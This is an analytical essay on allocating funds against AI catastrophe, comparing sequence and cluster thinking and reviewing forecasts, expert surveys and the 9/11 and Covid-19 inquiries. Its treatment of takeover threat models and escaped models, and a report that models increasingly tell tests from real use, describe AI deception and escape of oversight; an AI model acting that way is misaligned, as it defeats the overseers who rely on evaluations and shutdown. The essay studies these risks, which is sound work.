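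Dickens wants plans with several paths to success, so that one action can work even if the assumption behind another is false. If three actions each have an independent 50 per cent chance of working, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one works. That chance is lower if the actions tend to fail for the same reason. Dickens still draws all the paths in a single flowchart, which a sequence thinker could also do.

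Karnofsky's second argument is that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let any of them dominate. If one part of a forecasting system disagreed with the rest by a factor of ten billion, its builders would suspect a coding error. However, a critic on the EA Forum pointed out that this supports combining predictions, whereas a cluster thinker combines conclusions about what to do. If a funder averages ten forecasts of an AI takeover, gets 5 per cent, and multiplies that by a trillion future lives, the trillion still dominates the decision.

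The "optimiser's curse" is a further reason to distrust a single calculation. When a funder ranks many projects by rough estimates, the top project probably ranks first partly because its estimate is too high. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal (2026) simulated a choice between well-studied and speculative projects. The two kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A donor who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93 per cent of the time, and was usually wrong. A donor who ignored the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

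The donor can remedy this with only one model. If true effects have an average of zero and a spread of $\sigma_\mu$, and the estimates have errors with a spread of $\sigma_V$, the donor should multiply each estimate by $1/(1 + (\sigma_V/\sigma_\mu)^2)$. If true effects have a spread of 100 lives, the multiplier is 0.8 when errors have a spread of 50 and 0.2 when they have a spread of 200. A well-studied estimate of 250 lives then falls to 200 and a speculative estimate of 800 falls to 160, so the well-studied option ranks higher.

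This differs from sandboxing because a speculative estimate of 8,000 would be reduced to 1,600 and still be the highest. It is also hard to apply to AI safety, where nobody knows either spread. GiveWell's later approach, described in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, is mostly to adjust doubtful inputs sceptically and check how much the result depends on them.

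Karnofsky also compares a person following a long argument to a drunk who has found a clever reason to jump from a height. Adjusting the calculation wouldn't help, because the drunk would do it with the same impaired judgment. They need a rule that stops them regardless of the result. Funders' judgment is less impaired, but few of them have any experience of preventing an AI catastrophe.

### What a single model is good for

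Despite all this, Karnofsky thinks the world has a greater need for more sequence thinking than for more cluster thinking. A critic can inspect a chain of reasoning and say which step is wrong. It is much harder to argue with someone who finds no fault in your reasoning but gives it little weight anyway.

Sequence thinking also helps people discover things that conventional opinion has missed. Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted other people's views about the most worrying global catastrophic risks because they seemed to come from naive chains of logic. He later found that those people had done more research than he had assumed. Cluster thinking makes it easy to be too cautious in this way.

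He adds that people who reason through causes may ask naive questions at first but can end up with a deeper understanding that lets them make predictions in unfamiliar conditions. This matters for AI because nobody has experience with superintelligence. Karnofsky compromises by exploring ideas with sequence thinking and making the final choice with cluster thinking.

### One AI decision made both ways

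The foundation with 100 million dollars could use either method to choose between detecting misaligned models, DNA screening and a national emergency centre. Here is a possible chain of best guesses, with invented numbers:

1. There is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence in the next twenty years.
2. If so, there is a 20 per cent chance that it is misaligned and takes over.
3. A takeover would cost a trillion lives, counting future generations.
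4. Spending the whole 100 million on detection would prevent one in a thousand of these takeovers.

Detection therefore saves $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.001 \times 10^{12}$ lives in expectation, or 100 million. The foundation's analyst puts the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 50 million people at 20 per cent and expects screening to prevent one in twenty such pandemics, which saves 500,000 lives in expectation. The analyst thinks the centre would be useless against a superintelligence but would save 300,000 lives in other emergencies. Detection saves 200 times as many lives as screening, and would still save ten times as many if the analyst cut the estimate for detection by 95 per cent. The foundation should therefore fund only work on misaligned superintelligence.

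A cluster thinker could use a method that Trevor Levin, who writes about AI policy, described in *tlevin's Quick takes* (2023). To choose between a job and two degrees, Levin gave each argument a row in a spreadsheet and scored how strongly it supported each option. The table below uses invented scores and caps each perspective based on its robustness.

| Perspective | Cap | Detection | Screening | Centre |
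|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value calculation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarding against the worst known threat | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Record of similar projects | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance to check results early | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Usefulness if the threat model is wrong | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 8 | 11 | 9 |

Screening comes out slightly ahead. Levin used the totals to keep track of all the arguments and avoid counting any of them twice, not as a final answer.

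The two methods respond differently to new information. If the analyst decided that a takeover would mean the loss of a thousand trillion lives, detection's lead in the chain would grow from 200 times to 200,000 times, but the table would not change. If the analyst decided that detection would prevent only one takeover in a million, following the chain would mean moving all the money to screening, which already ranks first in the table. But if years of research made the calculation trustworthy enough to raise its cap from 3 to 9, detection would lead the table by 14 points to 11. Someone who wants to persuade a cluster thinker should therefore try to make the argument more reliable rather than raise the stakes.

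The chain has another flaw, which a careful sequence thinker could fix. In a comment on the GiveWell essay, Carl Shulman wrote that enormous gaps between causes often appear because people explore the largest possible benefits of one cause and not the others. The analyst counted future generations for the takeover but not for the pandemic. If one engineered pandemic in a thousand led to extinction, screening would save another 10 million lives in expectation, and detection's advantage over screening would shrink from 200 times to less than ten times.

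### Whether half a success is worth anything

In February 2025, tlevin described a disagreement with people at an effective altruism conference. They kept asking whether a particular policy or technical win would matter without another, harder win. Levin agreed that the harder win might never come, but he could describe scenarios in which it failed and the easier one still mattered a great deal. He saw the disagreement as one between cluster thinking and sequence thinking.

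Suppose the easier win is a law that makes AI companies report safety incidents, and the harder one is a treaty to halt superintelligence, with a 5 per cent chance of success. If the treaty succeeds, the law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. Someone who assumes the law is useless without the treaty values it at $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$ points. But if the law cuts the risk by even 1 point without the treaty, it is worth $0.2 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.15$ points, nearly six times as much.

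When the argument came up again on the forum, one reader replied that this was good sequence thinking. Levin had found a way the law could help, and a sequence thinker could add it to the model. Another reader accepted this but said that sequence thinkers tend to build models that are too simple, so they wrongly conclude that some steps are essential and others useless. The first reader doubted that anyone had evidence of such a tendency, and objected that the definition had changed. Karnofsky's distinction is about whether to use one model or weigh the conclusions of several, and a model can be incomplete in either case.

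The first reader seems right. The example needed only one extra term, and a cluster thinker who never imagined the law working alone would have undervalued it too.

*Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes the same dispute without using Karnofsky's terms. It contrasts work where each addition helps a little, like bricks in a wall, with work that is useless until finished, like a bridge. The post gives MIRI's call for a treaty as an example of bridge thinking, because MIRI considers anything less insufficient. A comment under the post suggests that the same work can change from one kind to the other. Small improvements in tools for understanding neural networks might achieve almost nothing until the tools become good, after which every improvement might help. Whether the incident law would be useful on its own depends on how AI policy works, and using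 more perspectives won't settle that.

### What a cap can hide

In the comments on the GiveWell essay, Robert Wiblin objects that cluster thinking can ignore a number that really is enormous. For example, people who believed the solar system was all there is might give a space charity five out of five for potential impact and still choose another charity. If astronomers then discovered 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, the potential impact would be $10^{22}$ times as large, but the decision would stay the same because the space charity already had full marks.

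Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking goes wrong less often, but in the cases that matter most. Extinction from AI may be one of those cases. If Wiblin is right, cluster thinking could lower the expected value of a funder's decisions even while improving most of them.

Nick Beckstead similarly argued, with smaller numbers, that several minor but certain considerations, such as an action being rude or against company policy, should not outweigh a plausible story in which the other choice causes a nuclear meltdown. Beckstead also worried that a well-run opera charity might be rated too highly against an average vaccine charity if management and transparency each counted as a separate perspective.

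Karnofsky replied that the cap should rise with an argument's robustness. Very uncertain arguments can matter only a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot, and highly certain ones can be decisive. This resolves the opera charity case, and probably the meltdown case if the story is credible enough. It also means that cluster thinking gives no fixed answer about AI takeover. Karnofsky denies that his approach rules out giving to prevent extinction, and he endorses taking precautions against the most threatening risks people can think of. But he rejects the reasoning of a person who feels unable to put a probability below one in a million, multiplies it by $10^{50}$ future lives, and concludes that a donation is overwhelmingly valuable. At MIRI's request, he added that MIRI considers the risk it works on highly probable. If MIRI is right, its case doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny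 probability by a huge number.

Choosing which perspectives to include also takes judgment, as choosing scenarios does in robust decision making. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the same comments that adding a slight variation of an existing model can change the combined answer a lot while adding almost no information. Adding a second copy of the last row to the foundation's table would make the centre win, with 13 points to screening's 12. Adding two extra copies of the second row instead would put detection ahead of screening, 14 to 13. Karnofsky agreed that the best solution is to track how independent the models are, but doing this for perspectives like "expert opinion" and "record of similar projects" requires more guesswork.

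A cluster thinker can also defend a fixed opinion by bringing up a new argument whenever someone refutes an old one. Helen Toner asked Karnofsky how to tell this from a sincere weighing of many perspectives, and he said it was often difficult. Writing down the perspectives and caps before scoring the projects would help, because a critic could then at least see when either had changed.

### General measures need robust arguments too

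Cluster thinking, which weighs many models, can lead a funder to choose a tailored measure, even though it comes from the same doubts about a single account of the future that motivate general measures. Karnofsky's donor chose a vaccine for one disease. In the foundation's table, DNA screening beat the emergency centre because it did better on track record and early checks. Unlike worldview diversification, cluster thinking also does not require a funder to divide the money.

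A general measure can also depend on a long chain of steps. If stopping an escaped model took four steps, from noticing the escape to shutting the model down, and each had an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the centre would succeed about 24 per cent of the time. The claim that it would also help against threats nobody has imagined is even less robust, so a consistent cluster thinker should limit the weight they give it, just as they do with the claim about a trillion future lives.

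Regression to normality doesn't consistently favour general measures either. Governments ordinarily support both emergency centres and product screening, but Winter and Bullock's call for almost unlimited spending on preparation is unusual and would need a very robust argument. A sequence thinker can also end up hedging. In the three-threat example, a funder who put the best-guess threat at 30 per cent would buy the general measure based on one calculation.

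## How well the path to catastrophe can be forecast

Whether the funder in the three-threat example should concentrate depends on how probable the best-guess threat is, so it matters how well anyone can estimate that. People who argue about AI forecasts often confuse three questions: how fast AI will improve, which harms it will make possible, and which path a catastrophe will take. Someone who knew in 2022 exactly how good AI would be at mathematics in 2026 would still not have known whether to pay for DNA screening or for detecting misaligned models.

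### How fast AI improves

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

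| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
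| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but his forecasts for the two tests were still far off. He says he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He also says he misread how scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

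Some forecasts were accurate. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, even though they had misjudged what AI would be able to do. The research group Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, found that the median forecast for that year was almost exact on FrontierMath (40 per cent, against an actual 40.7) and fairly close on most other tests. The exception was Cybench, which tests hacking skill and so matters to people worried about cyberattacks. The forecast for it was 20 percentage points too low.

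The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a wider range of subjects. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analysed the 38 of their 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests and in competitions. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent.

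Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The correlations between accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust, but so far it hasn't. A funder therefore can't settle the dispute between Krueger and his critics by checking who has the better forecasting record, at least until more questions resolve in 2030.

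The record on the speed of AI progress gives planners a reason to distrust any threat model that assumes AI will remain unable to do something for several more years, but it doesn't show which threat they should fear.

### Which harms become possible

AI models' high scores on biology tests suggest that they could help an amateur make a virus, which is a step in the threat model behind DNA screening. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that step in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble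 building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). AI did seem to help with individual steps. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

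Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but AI made no measurable difference to the success rate. So people who tend to underestimate how fast AI improves can also overestimate how much it helps a beginner with practical work. A planner can't correct for both mistakes by assuming that everything will happen sooner.

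The trial can't rule out a moderate effect, because only nine people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Combining the results of all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

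The trial provides even less evidence about later models. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since models, users' skill and tools for automating laboratory work are all improving. They also studied only novices. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and so might gain much more. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

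Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. A company can reasonably take that precaution even if the average novice gains little, since one success could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a company's tests may miss a dangerous ability.

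The trial gives the foundation with 100 million dollars reason to doubt that AI had made amateurs dangerous by mid-2025, but only a weak reason to cut spending on DNA screening, which has to work against the attackers of 2030. The foundation would learn more from repeating the trial with each generation of models than from another survey of opinion. The trial also shows how researchers can check a threat model one step at a time, though few steps in a takeover scenario are as easy to test.

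### What 272 experts expect

The most detailed recent evidence on the path to catastrophe comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

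Each expert rated only risks within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world where governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something judged comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

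Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
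| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order within the table means little. They also show only how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If such experts as a group are too worried or too relaxed, the true chance could lie far outside the interval.

These five risks overlap as paths to catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned model or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" is a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems. If a company in a hurry released a model that helped terrorists make a virus, the disaster would fit under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. A takeover could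 count under both dangerous capabilities and misalignment, a separate entry on the list. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, which comes from a taxonomy that places each risk under its closest heading.

The figures therefore can't supply the probabilities for the three-threat example, where exactly one threat happens, and they can't be added up either. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because they didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 labels mostly describe the same few disasters, the combined chance could be little higher than that of the top risk alone.

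They also describe the percentages as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies, since there are no past AI catastrophes to check the figures against. The panellists were specialists in AI risk with no established record as forecasters. Some had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Panellists rated only the risks in their own subjects, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and the ranking partly compares different groups.

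Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures for 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Much of the gap may come from the definition of catastrophe, since the threshold was 800 million deaths in those tournaments and one million for Saeri and colleagues. A $100 billion financial loss would also count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, even if nobody died.

All 272 experts also chose up to three risks from the whole list as their greatest concerns. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent. Some risks therefore concerned the experts more than others, but no risk came close to a majority.

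### Earlier surveys of safety researchers

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, had asked something closer to what a planner needs to know. In August 2020 they invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Seventy-five replied. The scenarios were:

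- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems, trained by accident to seek influence, escape human control.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose influence over the future.
- AI worsens a war between humans.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median answers varied little, from 10 to 12.5 per cent for each named scenario and 20 per cent for "other". Individual researchers spread their probabilities less evenly. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and nearly two thirds of the researchers gave 10 per cent or less to at least three of the options. But they had little confidence in their own figures, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

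How a planner groups these scenarios can reverse the decision. No single scenario has a median close to the 40 per cent break-even point in the three-threat example. But the first three all involve AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and the median researcher gave them a combined 50 per cent, which is above the break-even point. The combined figure applies only if one tailored measure works against all three. A test that catches a model plotting a sudden takeover might do nothing to stop humans from slowly losing influence to systems that have no hidden plan.

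The survey predates ChatGPT, but researchers' best guesses were already changing. Since entering the field, 69 per cent of respondents had come to think the scenario of a single hostile AI less likely. A funder who had committed everything to that scenario in their first year might have regretted it by 2020.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports a similar split in 17 interviews by the research organisation FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven of the experts at least partly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two, thought AI might take over only if a human told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and that of a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power at about 5 per cent. Gillian Hadfield described an economy that collapses because people can't trust the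 AI systems running its banks and courts. Four people leaned towards the view that events would be too complicated for any simple story.

McLean's numbers are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview, and nobody from MIRI was available. Support for the takeover story would probably have been stronger if MIRI's staff had been included.

### What a flat spread of opinion means

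People who favour hedging can point to all three studies, which show that specialists still disagree about the path after years of discussion. If the danger is spread over many threats, a measure tailored to one of them will probably target the wrong one. Disagreement about the named threats supports spreading money over several of them. The case for general measures rests more on the 20 per cent for "other" in 2020 and on the interviewees who expected something too complicated to name. Most of the "other" scenarios that researchers described to Clarke and colleagues had no public write-up, so hardly anyone could have been designing a defence against them.

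Concentrators reply that averaging the forecasts of a mixed panel hides the views of the experts with better reasons. In the Delphi study's comments on misalignment, some experts thought misaligned AI could attack critical infrastructure by 2030, while others thought AI had no goals of its own. One of those views is badly wrong, and averaging the two sides' forecasts produces a figure that neither side believes.

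Suppose half a panel puts a takeover at 70 per cent and half puts it at 5 per cent. The average is 37.5 per cent, so a funder using the three-threat example would buy the general measure, which averts 35 per cent of the harm. The tailored measure would have averted 57.5 per cent if the first group is right, but less than 9 per cent if the second is. A funder who has no idea which group to believe should still use the average, because it reflects that ignorance. But if the funder could find out which group was right before choosing, the expected share of harm averted would rise from 35 to about 46 per cent. Research that settled the disagreement would therefore add about 11 percentage points, which is more than the general measure's advantage over the tailored one at the average forecast.

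Advocates of concentration still have to show which panellists have the better reasons. Short-run accuracy in the tournament did not help with this, and confidence is a poor guide when the typical safety researcher reports having little. Experiments such as the biology trial can settle some disagreements about a single step on the path to catastrophe. For the other disagreements, a funder has to judge the arguments, as the panellists were already doing.

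Evenly spread probabilities also don't imply evenly spread harm. The Delphi study puts a $100 billion loss and human extinction in the same top category, so Krueger could accept every percentage in it and still put extinction first. The study also didn't cover which defences would work.

AI may improve the forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The foundation is also asking a conditional question, namely how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if it paid for detection instead of screening, and an AI forecaster's answer would be as hard to check as the Delphi panel's.

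## Catastrophes that planners did not foresee

In 2020, a group of safety researchers gave a median of 20 per cent to "other" scenarios, allowing for a catastrophe that none of the named threat models describes. Supporters of general measures often add that history supports their view, because disasters tend to happen in ways nobody prepared for.

Most disasters may be unforeseen even if planners are good at foresight, because preparation prevents some disasters and people forget the ones that didn't happen. Suppose planners foresee 80 out of 100 dangerous events and stop 95 per cent of those. Four foreseen events and all 20 unforeseen ones become disasters, so 83 per cent of the disasters are unforeseen. After Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, Britain screened travellers and traced contacts. It had three cases and no onward spread, and few people now remember this as a success for planning.

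The example isn't a reason to ignore unforeseen threats. They make up most of the remaining danger, so the next dollar may do more good if spent on them, provided the existing defences stay in place. But counting disasters won't show how often planners fail. It is more useful to examine who foresaw what before particular disasters, as official inquiries have done for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for Covid-19.

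### Aircraft as weapons

The commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks for the US government found failures of "imagination, policy, capabilities, and management". People often take the first of these to mean that nobody had thought of using a hijacked airliner as a weapon. But the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its final report, lists several people who had:

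- In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, possibly intending to crash it into the Eiffel Tower.
- In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.
- In August 1998 US intelligence received an uncorroborated report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center.
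- Also in 1998, the White House counterterrorism chief, Richard Clarke, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington.
- In August 1999 analysts at the US aviation regulator considered a "suicide hijacking operation" by al-Qaeda. They thought it unlikely, because dead hijackers couldn't bargain for the release of prisoners.

Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon. They dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

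When the 9/11 Commission described a failure of imagination, it partly meant that officials had not grasped the scale of the danger. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, urged the national security adviser to imagine the aftermath of a strike that killed "hundreds".

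The 9/11 Commission also found that agencies had no habit of turning an imagined attack into something they could look for. US intelligence had developed a method for this after Pearl Harbor, mostly to use against the Soviet Union. Analysts worked out how an enemy might attack, listed the signs that would reveal the plan, collected information on those signs, and set up defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never did this for hijacked aircraft. If it had, analysts would soon have realised that the terrorists needed a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet, and that flight training was a sign to watch for. The warnings did not change when the FBI reported in July 2001 that terrorists might be interested in flight training in Arizona, or when it arrested a man in August who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school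 in Minnesota.

This method is a form of threat modelling, so the commission's criticism supports more detailed threat models at least as much as it supports general measures. Clarke argued in his defence that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands, "probably hundreds of thousands". No agency could have applied all four steps to each of them. The commission accepted that the relevant signals are much easier to pick out after the event.

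Planners with the wrong threat model can still find weaknesses that matter, and some fixes work against more than one threat. A commission on aviation security set up in 1996 was mainly worried about bombs and did not mention suicide hijackings, but it did point out that airports were lax in screening passengers and what they carried. Stronger cockpit doors would have obstructed hijackers whether they wanted to take hostages or use the plane as a weapon, although they would not have stopped a bomb in the luggage.

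### A plan for the wrong pandemic

The *Module 1 report* of Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's 2019 risk assessment contained two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people in Britain, and the other was a new disease, modelled on the coronavirus SARS, that would kill 200. Covid-19 fell between them, with more than 225,000 deaths by June 2023.

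Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those would die if there was no effective treatment. For the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020, that meant:

$$67{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.025 = 837{,}500 \text{ deaths}$$

The strategy also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so it aimed to cope with deaths on this scale and contained little about preventing them. Officials thought it would work for other diseases too, and described it as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that giving up on prevention was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He had an interest in blaming the strategy, since he had been responsible for it for 18 months. But the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty,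 "half" agreed with him, and said planners hadn't thought enough about how to stop a pandemic.

Mengesha and colleagues cite this case as evidence that capabilities designed for one scenario rarely work well in others. They say the response was ineffective because influenza planning failed to anticipate transmission by people without symptoms. But according to Hallett's history, infection without symptoms was also widespread in the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so a good influenza plan would have allowed for it.

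Britain wasn't ready for influenza either. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic and showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020 the government had not fully acted on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons.

Some of the preparation for pandemic influenza was used against COVID-19. The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) reports that the government used its stockpile of protective equipment and based the Coronavirus Act on a draft influenza bill written after Cygnus. The government had no detailed plans for shielding vulnerable people, supporting jobs or coping with disruption to schools. An influenza pandemic could have required these measures too.

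Some of Britain's most useful preparation for Covid-19 was originally for leaving the European Union without a deal. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, studied its supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines, and ministers told the inquiry that this made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic. But the same work had diverted 56 of the 94 staff in the government's emergency planning secretariat, and the board responsible for pandemic readiness didn't meet for a year. Capacity built for one emergency can help in another, but building it can delay work on a danger that planners already know about.

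### What the coronavirus exercises had recommended

British officials had also rehearsed for a coronavirus outbreak. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 during the SARS outbreak, drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. Two years later, Britain's Health Protection Agency noted that countries with large SARS outbreaks had controlled them through contact tracing and isolation, without a rapid test or a vaccine.

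In February 2016 Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It later partly completed some of them, but not the briefing paper or the quarantine planning. A separate project on how East Asian countries ran quarantines stopped when the department cut its workload.

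South Korea had responded to MERS by building a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it detected Covid-19 cases and began isolating people who might spread the disease. Advocates of concentrating on best-guess threats can cite this example because South Korea had prepared for one disease and then faced a closely related one. Advocates of hedging broadly can cite it too, because the laboratories could also have tested for many other diseases.

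### Unimagined, unheeded and unfunded threats

A disaster can surprise a government for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Kind of surprise | What happened beforehand | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unimagined | Nobody described the threat | General measures |
| Unheeded | Somebody described it, but those in charge did not act | Better ways to check warnings and act on them |
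| Unfunded | The government accepted that it needed a defence, but did not provide the money or staff | Paying for the defence |

The attacks of September 2001 resulted mostly from a failure to heed a known threat. The failure to prepare for Covid-19 was partly due to unheeded warnings and partly due to a lack of funding. The virus was new, but one expert told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020, and the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

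The case for general measures is clear only when nobody has imagined the threat. General capacity can also help when a government ignores a warning, but a government that won't act on a clear warning about influenza may also fail to maintain an emergency centre for threats it can't name.

The distinction affects the invented three-threat example, in which threat B is known and threat C is something nobody has foreseen. Suppose the funder can't usefully address A and has to choose between a measure tailored to B and the general measure. With B at 30 per cent and C at 20, the tailored measure averts 27.5 per cent of the expected harm and the general measure averts 35. If three quarters of C is actually known threats that people have neglected, and the tailored measure works against those too, B rises to 45 per cent and C falls to 5. The tailored measure then averts 38.75 per cent, more than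 the general measure. However, if each neglected threat needs its own defence, the general measure may still be better.

It is also too easy to find a prediction after the event, because among hundreds of thousands of warnings, one will resemble almost anything that happens. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, US officials knew that a Japanese attack was coming but thought the most likely targets were in Southeast Asia. They had predicted the class of event but not the place. For each surprise in AI, it is therefore worth asking both whether people predicted the class of failure and whether they predicted how it would happen.

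### Bad behaviour learned from insecure code

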